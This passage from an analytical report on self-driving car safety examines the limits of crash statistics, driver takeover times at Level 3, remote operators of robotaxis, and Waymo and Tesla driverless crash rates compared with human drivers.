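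Goodall (2024), as summarised by Cicchino, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of highway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. This weakens Tesla's claim that Autopilot reduces crashes but doesn't prove that Autopilot increases them. The adjustment also can't remove differences within a type of road. For example, drivers tend to switch these systems off on sharp curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

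Crash rates also depend heavily on the driver. Compared with Rogue drivers aged 25 to 64, those under 25 ran into the vehicle ahead about two and a half times as often per mile, and those 65 or over did so half as often. The gap between older and middle-aged drivers is as large as the benefit of emergency braking. If cautious people use Autopilot more or less than reckless people do, a comparison of crash rates will partly measure differences between drivers.

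Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Tesla's typically count crashes in which an air bag or a similar device deployed, and NHTSA found that air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing Tesla's rate with the national rate of police-reported crashes would therefore make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are. Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids this error because both rates use the same definition. But Tesla doesn't learn of every crash, even severe ones, because a car can't send a report if it has no mobile signal or if the impact breaks its antenna.

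### Why 4,000 reports don't give a crash rate

Critics' counts of Tesla's crashes don't show how often its cars crash per mile. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) finds that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's drivers probably also cover more miles with such systems than any other company's drivers.

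Crash rates can't be calculated from crash counts without the matching mileage. With 85% of the crashes, Tesla's drivers would have about 70% fewer crashes per mile than drivers of other makes if they covered 95% of all Level 2 miles, but nearly four times as many if they covered 60%. Neither Tesla's Level 2 mileage nor that of other makes is public.

Lambert's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a Tesla failed to respond to a stopped truck or its driver floored the accelerator. NHTSA has the full reports, but its FSD investigators found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling might have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility.

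In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its total mileage in each month since July 2024, broken down by model and driving mode (FSD, Autopilot, cruise control or manual). With complete crash reports, the agency could use those figures to calculate a crash rate for each mode. But it did not ask for mileage by road type, so a difference in crash rates between FSD and manual driving could still reflect the safety of highways rather than the safety of the software.

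## What fails when the human is on call but not watching?

Level 3 systems don't require drivers to watch the road, which Level 2 drivers are supposed to do but many don't. While a Level 3 system is on, Ana may read or watch a film, as long as she takes the wheel when the car signals her to.

Being on call spares the driver the long watching that people do badly, but it also limits which machine errors she can correct. A Level 2 driver who is watching can brake for a ladder even if the software misclassifies it as a shadow. A Level 3 driver who is reading probably won't, because the car alerts her only if the software detects a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gets into 100 situations it can't handle. It detects 95 of them and alerts its driver, who handles 95% of those. About five end badly because she responds too late or in the wrong way. If the five undetected situations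 also end badly, a perfect response to every alert would prevent only about half of the failures.

### From the alert to the steering wheel

When an alert comes, Ana has to notice it, look at the road, understand the traffic around her, decide what to do, and then steer or brake. These steps can overlap. At 120 kilometres an hour (75 mph), her car travels 33 metres for every second they take.

Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed several of these steps in a simulator for *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. Sixty people either drove by hand, supervised an automated car, or rode in it while reading or playing Tetris on a tablet. The table shows how long it took for 90% of the most distracted drivers to complete each step, and how far a car travels in that time at 120 kilometres an hour.

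| Action after the alert | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

The first row covers both noticing and looking. The researchers treated a look at the mirror or speedometer as a sign that the driver was starting to understand the situation, and they didn't time deciding and steering separately. The last two rows suggest that some people drove for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. People driving by hand also took a while to check after the same warning, so the automation didn't cause all of that delay. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower.

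Despite these times, drivers who had just taken over braked for the hazard as promptly as those who had been driving all along, and crashes and near misses were about as common in both groups. But the simulated car made the job easy by alerting drivers every time they had to take over, driving safely until they did, and stopping by itself if they hadn't done so within ten seconds. It sometimes had to stop, so ten seconds was too short for some people, even after a drive of about five minutes.

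### How long does a takeover take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of takeover times, covering 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time here means the time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

The studies reported 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels 91 metres. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation among the averages, not among individual drivers. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

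Some conditions made a large difference when researchers compared them within the same study:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 seconds |
| Having more time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| Receiving an alert, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |

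At 120 kilometres an hour, a car travels another 44 metres during the delay caused by a hand-held device. Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, but that delay is less worrying, because a driver who isn't in a hurry can check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes the wheel.

The mean of 2.72 seconds covers fast and slow drivers, including many who had nothing to distract them or had to respond urgently. Kuehn's team found that it took seven or eight seconds for nine in ten heavily distracted drivers to switch off the automation. This longer time is more useful for safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't establish how much warning is safe. Their averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

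The value of an alert is also uncertain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts shorten takeover times by 64.7%, a far larger effect than 0.58 seconds out of about three. Neither figure measures what happens when a Level 3 car fails to detect a hazard. In Zhang's collection, the experiments without alerts mostly involved Level 2 automation, whose drivers were supposed to be watching. A Level 3 driver who is reading a book may not respond to the hazard at all.

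Zhang and colleagues recommend banning hand-held tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. That would remove a clear source of delay, but a driver with nothing to do may get sleepy. Kuehn and colleagues report early results from a second study in which even well-rested people couldn't stay alert during long automated drives without another task. In the few studies that tested it, having their eyes closed before the alert slowed people's takeovers by 1.19 seconds. A film on a mounted screen may therefore be a better compromise than a phone or no task at all, though a five-minute experiment is too short to establish this.

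### Quick hands and slow understanding

A driver can take the wheel promptly and still drive badly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how much time drivers need to take over. When the car gives them little time, they respond sooner but tend to overreact. Many experiments allow seven seconds, yet one of the best-known found that drivers given that much warning still had a poor grasp of the situation.

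Researchers recommend giving drivers a total of 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Across ten of the studies in the review, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. The recommended total was six seconds longer, so the takeover used less than a third of it.

Earlier warnings help only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early alert for a false alarm and ignore it. The review favours cars that estimate how long the driver will need and time the warning accordingly. This is sensible, but it requires predicting how someone who may be asleep or absorbed in a game will respond. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good takeover. The review found 38 measures, including how hard the driver braked and how well they kept their lane, and warns that the choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion.

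Pipkorn (2022), in *Driver visual attention before and after take-over requests during automated driving*, studied drivers on public roads rather than in a simulator, and also concluded that they may take control before they are aware of their surroundings or of a possible threat. They looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers do for up to 15 seconds after the alert to take over, during which a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels half a kilometre.

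When a driver has to take over, her spare mental capacity may matter more than what she knows about the traffic. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and Anvari, 2025) used statistical models to predict how people in a simulator would take over. Those who were more aware of the situation responded faster, but spare mental capacity was the better predictor of how well they drove afterwards. These predictions don't prove cause, but they suggest that an alert with a summary of the traffic won't fully help a driver who is still thinking about her film.

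### Google dropped the handover and Mercedes paused it

In 2012, before any carmaker sold a Level 3 car, Google lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways. The employees promised to keep watching the road, but cameras in the cars showed that they soon stopped. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was travelling at about 65 miles an hour. Google gave up on handing control back to a driver and set out to build cars that didn't need one, a project that later became Waymo.

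This trial is weaker evidence about Level 3 than its fame suggests, because the employees were supposed to be supervising. It mainly showed that people quickly relax around a machine that works. It didn't test whether someone who is allowed to look away can take over when a clear alert gives them ten seconds to do so.

Carmakers that did pursue Level 3 kept it within narrow limits. Honda began leasing 100 sedans in Japan in 2021 with a system for traffic jams, and BMW introduced one in Germany in 2024. China approved two models for restricted use in December 2025. In Britain, drivers using automated lane keeping must take over within ten seconds of an alert, according to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*. Some of the people in Kuehn's simulator failed to do so in that time.

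When Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023, it became the first system there that let private owners take their eyes off the road (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). Its top speed was 95 kilometres an hour (59 mph) in Germany but only 60 (37 mph) in the United States, according to Carscoops. It couldn't operate in rain or at night (Particle.news, *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*). Germany was the only European country where owners could legally use it, and in the United States they could use it only on some highways in California and Nevada.

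In January 2026 Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the updated S-Class. A spokesman said that it offered customers little benefit and was expensive to develop. WardsAuto reports that American buyers will instead get an advanced Level 2 system, which means the driver must watch the road again. Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour. It is also setting up a driverless taxi service in Abu Dhabi, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026).

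Mercedes's reasons are commercial and don't show that drivers were failing to take over. But the takeover problem helps explain why Level 3 is hard to sell. During an eight-second warning, a car travels 133 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and 289 metres at 130, roughly the speed Mercedes is now aiming for. The faster car has to detect trouble more than twice as far ahead, or be able to slow down safely by itself. A system limited to slow traffic and good weather avoids much of this difficulty, but its owner can seldom use it.

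There are not yet enough Level 3 cars on the road for crash records to show how often real takeovers fail. Federal data also group Level 3 crashes with robotaxi crashes, so a few Level 3 crashes would be easy to overlook.

### The on-call human at a remote desk

Even with no one in the driver's seat, a robotaxi that gets stuck can contact a person at a remote desk, who gives either remote advice or remote driving. In remote advice, the person answers a query from the car or suggests a route, and the software still does the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a mobile connection.

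Neither job helps much with a sudden hazard. When a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 miles an hour and hit a student, its remote worker in Michigan became involved only afterwards. The worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Remote workers mainly help with problems that can be handled while the car is stopped.

A Waymo car encountered a problem of this kind when it met a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

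The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The signals are meant to protect children, but the question did not cover whether any were nearby.

The software had stopped correctly, but a wrong answer from a person over a thousand miles away set the car moving again. The experiments on human and AI decisions also showed that human supervisors can spoil a machine's correct action. The software was also at fault, because it couldn't recognise the signals with confidence and acted on a single answer that its own camera images should have shown to be wrong. The mistake wasn't unique to remote supervision, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

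Tesla's robotaxi crashes show what can go wrong with remote driving. Electrek (2026) counted three by July 2026 in which a remote operator was in control:

- In Austin in July 2025, the software wouldn't move the car forward and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The operator accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. The monitor reported minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*.
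- In Austin in January 2026, the monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes the federal crash reports on both Austin crashes.
- In Houston, a Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road and an operator took over before it crashed. ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* identifies the federal report as number 13781-15395.

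In all three crashes, the software had stopped or needed help, and the person who took over then hit something. A bad Level 3 takeover follows the same sequence, except that the remote operator works through a screen and can't feel the car move. The next table compares the remote operator's position with the Level 3 driver's.

| Failure | On-call driver in the car | Remote worker |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the scene | Takes the wheel before checking the traffic | Says that a bus's signals are off |
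| Handling the car badly | Brakes or steers too hard | Drives over a kerb into a fence |
| Not responding | Is asleep or absorbed in a film | Has lost the connection or is helping another car |
| Never receiving an alert | Keeps reading | Keeps waiting |

The Austin cases illustrate the first two kinds of remote failure but not the other two, which follow from how remote work is organised. The remote worker has one advantage over a Level 3 driver, since the car has usually stopped before she gets involved. That helps explain why the Austin crashes happened at less than 10 miles an hour and did little harm.

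### Why there is no error rate for remote staff

Three crashes aren't enough to work out how often Tesla's operators crash when they take control, because Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers, as Electrek points out. Three crashes in 300 takeovers would be a rate of one in 100, but three in 30,000 would be one in 10,000.

Even with that number, a fair comparison would be difficult. Remote operators take over where the software has failed, such as at a construction site or a dead end. A driver in the car might also crash more often in such places, so comparing remote operators with average drivers would repeat the mistake of comparing motorway miles with city miles. A better test would have people in the car and people at a desk attempt similar awkward manoeuvres.

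Mistakes in remote advice are even harder to count, because many cause no crash. If a wrong answer sends a car past a school bus and the car hits nobody, the mistake doesn't have to appear in the federal crash record. The NTSB could reconstruct the Austin case from video, and the bus had cameras that film passing vehicles. To work out how often advisers are wrong, investigators would need to know how many questions advisers answer and check a random sample of the answers, including ones that drew no complaint.

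The crash record can also make a person's mistake look like the machine's. The federal order counts crashes that begin shortly after the automation switches off, so a collision just after a remote takeover looks like any other robotaxi crash in the totals. Outsiders did not learn that people had been driving in the two Austin crashes until May 2026, when Tesla stopped withholding the narratives of its 17 robotaxi crashes. In the Houston report, a separate data field shows that a person was driving. This makes such cases easier to find, but it doesn't show how many remote takeovers ended safely.

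## Which crashes fall and which remain when nobody supervises?

A remote worker can rarely help with a sudden hazard, so once the driver's seat is empty, the software has to avoid the crashes that a driver would have prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many such crashes drivers prevented in Waymo's early test fleet. It lists every contact between a Waymo car and another object over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained test driver at the wheel. Waymo also simulated what would have happened each time a driver took over if the software had stayed in control.

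### What the test drivers prevented

For each takeover, the team gave the software the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data and calculated where it would have driven the car. If that path met another road user's, a model of human reactions predicted whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time. In these simulations, more than 99.9% of takeovers had not prevented any contact.

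| Kind of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reverses into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but the driver's takeover made them milder. The drivers therefore prevented 27 of the 47 contacts. Without the drivers, there would have been about 2.4 times as many contacts, a factor between the fog car's 1.8 and the ladder car's 10.5 in the earlier example.

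The drivers mostly prevented collisions with vehicles that were crossing, turning or changing lanes. They could do little to avoid being hit from behind, since a driver waiting at a red light seldom has room to move. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an air bag in at least one vehicle. The drivers prevented or softened five of these, including a head-on collision with a car on the wrong side of the road.

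Even in simulation, the software never left the road, hit a fixed object, or drove into a pedestrian or cyclist. Those kinds of crashes make up about 60% of human drivers' fatal crashes on similar urban roads.

Nearly all of the contacts involved a mistake by another road user, so they mainly show how often test drivers made up for other people's mistakes rather than the car's. Waymo also chose drivers with good records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, so car owners would probably prevent fewer contacts. The simulated outcomes are predictions, and a real driver in the other car might have reacted differently. Only 65,000 of the miles were driverless, and the one contact in those miles was another car rear-ending the Waymo.

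### 64 crashes in 50 million miles

By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven enough driverless miles for researchers to count real crashes. The IIHS study of July 2026 covers driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. After the filtering described earlier, 159 crashes remained. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, including 64 that happened while its cars were driverless. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage.

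Waymo's 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. According to Collision Repair Mag, human drivers in the same places had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The comparison leaves out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not operate driverless cars at the time.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers, at their average rate for the four cities, would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result by more than 40 percentage points.

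The 68% reduction also depends on which crashes IIHS judged serious enough for a police report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS means "automated driving system"), Jang (2026) used an LLM to apply a written standard to the same federal reports. The LLM classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count of reportable driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, it would be 79 instead of 64, and the reduction would be 61%.

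Both counts could be too low, because companies leave details out of their narratives. In at least 18% of the crashes where an air bag deployed, the narrative that Jang's LLM read didn't mention the deployment. But Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so errors of this size would not reverse the finding.

### From crossing traffic to the car behind

Some types of Waymo crash fell much more than others. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), single-vehicle crashes fell by 85%. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were rear-ended only 40% less often.

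*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the rates of 11 types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest total reduction. The rate of such collisions with a reported injury was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and the rate of those in which an air bag deployed was 91% lower (76% to 98%). No type of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers.

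Waymo's safety page extends the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The next table gives Waymo's counts of crashes with a reported injury and the number the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The totals and shares are calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Kind of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change | Share of human crashes | Share of Waymo crashes |
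|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| One vehicle runs into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Sideswipe or other lateral | 68 | 12 | −82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| Secondary (follows another collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% | 5% | 13% |
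| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 4% |
| Other or not listed | 55 | 19 | −65% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% | 100% | 100% |

Front-to-rear crashes per mile fell by about half, but their share of all crashes rose from a sixth to almost half. As in the invented fleet described earlier, this happened because other crashes fell much further.

The Waymo car is probably the one in front in most of these collisions. Every rear-end collision has a car in front and a car behind, so human drivers as a group are in each position equally often. By the IIHS rates, Waymo cars are behind at 9% of the human rate and in front at 60%, so they are behind about 0.15 times as often as they are in front. Jang estimated 0.12 with a method that doesn't need mileage, though it used the same federal reports.

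Air bag data support the same conclusion. In crashes where at least one vehicle's air bag deploys, a given human driver's own car has a deployment about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-sixth of the time for a Waymo car. We would expect this difference if other cars often hit Waymo's from behind, because such a crash tends to set off the striking car's front air bags.

The software also now seems to prevent many of the crashes that test drivers used to prevent. In the 2020 study, Waymo's cars would have had five severe contacts with crossing or turning vehicles over 6.1 million miles without test drivers to intervene, or about 0.8 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is similar, at 0.9 per million. Its driverless cars have since had 12 intersection crashes that deployed an air bag in 271.3 million miles, or 0.04 per million. Five mostly simulated contacts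 are a weak baseline, and the cities differ, but the drop is too large to be explained by chance alone.

Some kinds of crash have not clearly become rarer. Waymo reports nine head-on crashes with an air bag deployment where it would expect 13 from human drivers, and 19 secondary crashes where it would expect 30. Neither difference is statistically significant. Even a car that software keeps in its lane can't always avoid another vehicle that crosses into it.

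### Is San Francisco Waymo's best city or its worst?

IIHS found a much smaller benefit in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but Waymo reports that San Francisco had the largest reduction in injury crashes of the three cities.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate of the difference | IIHS, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
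| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |

Waymo's estimates differ between cities mostly because its human benchmark varies more than threefold, while Waymo's injury rate varies little.

Waymo raises the human injury rate in that benchmark on the assumption that people don't report 32% of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often dense areas with more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable in principle, but without the first, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

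The IIHS figures also cover an earlier period and include crashes without injuries, which human drivers often don't report. One possible explanation is that San Franciscans are especially unlikely to report minor crashes, which would make the human rate there look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. Until someone compares the same types of crashes over the same period, neither 35% nor 90% is a reliable figure for San Francisco.

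Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles is a simpler mistake that can distort the benchmark even more. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles that crash, but national statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

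The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. For an individual passenger, a sober, attentive driver in a new car might be a fairer comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which was still under peer review at the time. It found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. There is no similar comparison with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

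### Who caused the crash, and who counted it?

Waymo's crash rates include every collision regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame. *Rise of the machines* found that automated cars were unlikely to be the main contributor to their crashes. But a car can obey every rule and still make a crash more likely by surprising other people. In all three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists in the 2020 study, the Waymo car had stopped in a way the pedestrian or cyclist may not have expected. However, other vehicles rear-end Waymo cars less often than human-driven cars, so Waymo cars probably avoid more crashes than any unexpected braking causes.

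The companies' own accounts are a poor basis for judging blame. Jang instructed an LLM to read each account and record which vehicle struck the other, based only on where they touched. Separate data on the damaged areas showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the LLM recorded this in only seven of them. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how the companies described the crashes. The estimate of 0.12 therefore uses the damage data.

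Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a robotaxi with nobody inside. Someone was hurt in 14% of those crashes and 44% of the driverless crashes with passengers, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. By a rough calculation, the 81% drop in injury crashes that IIHS found would have been about 70% if injuries had been as common in every Waymo crash as in those with passengers. Waymo replies that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes in which an air bag deployed also fell, by 82%. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the drop in injury crashes.

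Waymo employees did most of the research, and even IIHS had to use the company's mileage and crash reports. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the 68% reduction would still be about 65%. Waymo also publishes the report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can check which crashes it included. An earlier company paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), estimated a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. The independent estimate is more favourable, which is reassuring, though the two cover different periods.

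Deaths are too rare to compare yet, and Waymo does not publish a separate rate for them. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the 36,500 deaths estimated for 2019 amount to about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths could be partly luck. The evidence on serious injuries is stronger. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 or so it estimates human drivers would have had.

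Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This fits the road data, where somebody else often starts the remaining crashes. But Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they reconstruct crashes that human drivers caused, so they can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes that the software might make.

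### What crash reports show without mileage

Jang's study includes every company that files driverless crash reports, because it compares only the mix of crash types. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. Both findings fit Waymo's crash rates. They don't show whether the other companies' cars are safe, because a company could have twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers and still have the same mix as they do.

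Another study seems to contradict the finding on turns. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles did better in most matched scenarios, but they had accidents 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as often while turning.

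Ratios like these, calculated without mileage, depend on how many other crashes the vehicles have. Suppose automation halves the number of crashes while turning and cuts all others by three-quarters. Crashes while turning would then be twice as common relative to the rest, so the ratio could be about 2 even though turning had become safer. Similarly, if everyone drives equally often at dawn and dusk, a ratio of 5.25 means added danger at those times only if other crashes fell by less than about 81%. A fleet that drove more at dusk than other vehicles would also have a higher ratio.

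Abdel-Aty and Ding also combined supervised and driverless vehicles, so their result can't show which kind has trouble in low light. For turning, Waymo's figures are better evidence about its own fleet because they include mileage, and they show its largest improvement over human drivers in intersection crashes. But the human mileage data don't record the time of day, so the figures can't rule out a real weakness at dusk.

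Companies' towing practices can also distort the mix of crash types. When Jang counted every crash that ended with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes as they did for human drivers. But robotaxi companies tow a car whenever it can't continue by itself, even after a bump. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no serious reversing crashes remained.

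Crash reports from supervised and driverless cars differ partly because of how the crashes were selected. In NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, 45% of the crashes involved a Tesla hitting something in its path, while Waymo's most common injury crash is a rear-end collision in which the Waymo is usually the car in front. Human supervision probably explains part of this difference, since a distracted supervisor can fail to react to a stopped truck. But NHTSA had excluded many crashes for which another driver was to blame, so the two sets would differ even if the cars drove equally well.

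Crash rates per mile are comparable only if they count the same kinds of crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared human ride-hail drivers, supervised test cars and driverless cars in San Francisco, and found that the test cars crashed about as often as the human drivers. Its rates ranged from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above the 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles in the IIHS comparison, so they must include many minor crashes. The driverless data covered only about 1 million miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise.

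### Tesla takes the monitor out of the car

Tesla's Robotaxi service should let us compare crashes before and after a company removes safety monitors from its cars. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor on board. It had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the distance at roughly 800,000 paid miles, which works out to about 17.5 crashes per million miles.

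Fortune also reported Electrek's conclusion that the cars crashed nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. That comparison is unfair to Tesla because the 14 crashes include backing into objects at 1 or 2 miles an hour, which few people would report.

The record without monitors is newer. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* cites Tesla's claim of no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. It counts 43 Robotaxi crash reports. Without the 14 early reports, 29 remain, including at least one crash with a monitor on board. Even if all 29 crashes had been driverless, the rate would be about 9 per million miles, half the earlier rate.

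This doesn't show that the monitors were useless or that removing them made the cars safer. Electrek points out that no data exist on how often the monitors prevented a crash, which Waymo's simulations were meant to estimate for its own cars. Tesla's software also changed over the same period, and the company chooses where its cars drive without a monitor. The mileage runs to mid-October, but some crashes from that month may be missing from the federal file.

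Most of the driverless miles are also very recent. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that Tesla claimed only about an eighth of the October total in July. If both figures count the same kind of driving, nearly 90% of the miles were driven in the following three months.

The driverless cars also drive in easy conditions, keeping to small areas of low-speed streets and car parks. None of the 43 crashes happened on a highway, and the median speed before a crash was 1 mile an hour, partly because other vehicles hit some of the cars while they were stopped. Tesla also tests its purpose-built Cybercab with human drivers on faster roads. Those test cars had four reported crashes in September 2026, one of them at 53 miles an hour, and two of the four caused injuries. The faster roads are a more likely explanation for the injuries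 than the presence of a driver, so comparing the two fleets directly would be misleading.

Even so, 3.11 million miles without an injury is encouraging if Tesla's count is complete. Based on Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have had between one and two. But that benchmark is for the streets where Waymo drives. Human drivers would probably injure fewer people on slower streets too, and Tesla has not published the mileage by street needed to estimate how many fewer.

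## Which new failures appear in driverless fleets?

A driverless car can fail badly without crashing. It can drive past a school bus that is letting children off, or block a street that an ambulance needs. Some of the people harmed by such failures never appear in crash statistics. Human drivers make these mistakes too, but they can usually improvise once they notice. A driverless car has nobody on board to do that, and a single fault can cause the same mistake in many of a fleet's cars.

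### The car that stopped for a school bus and drove on

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat came out of a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing. It then steered around the front of the bus and down the other side, passing close to children who were getting off.

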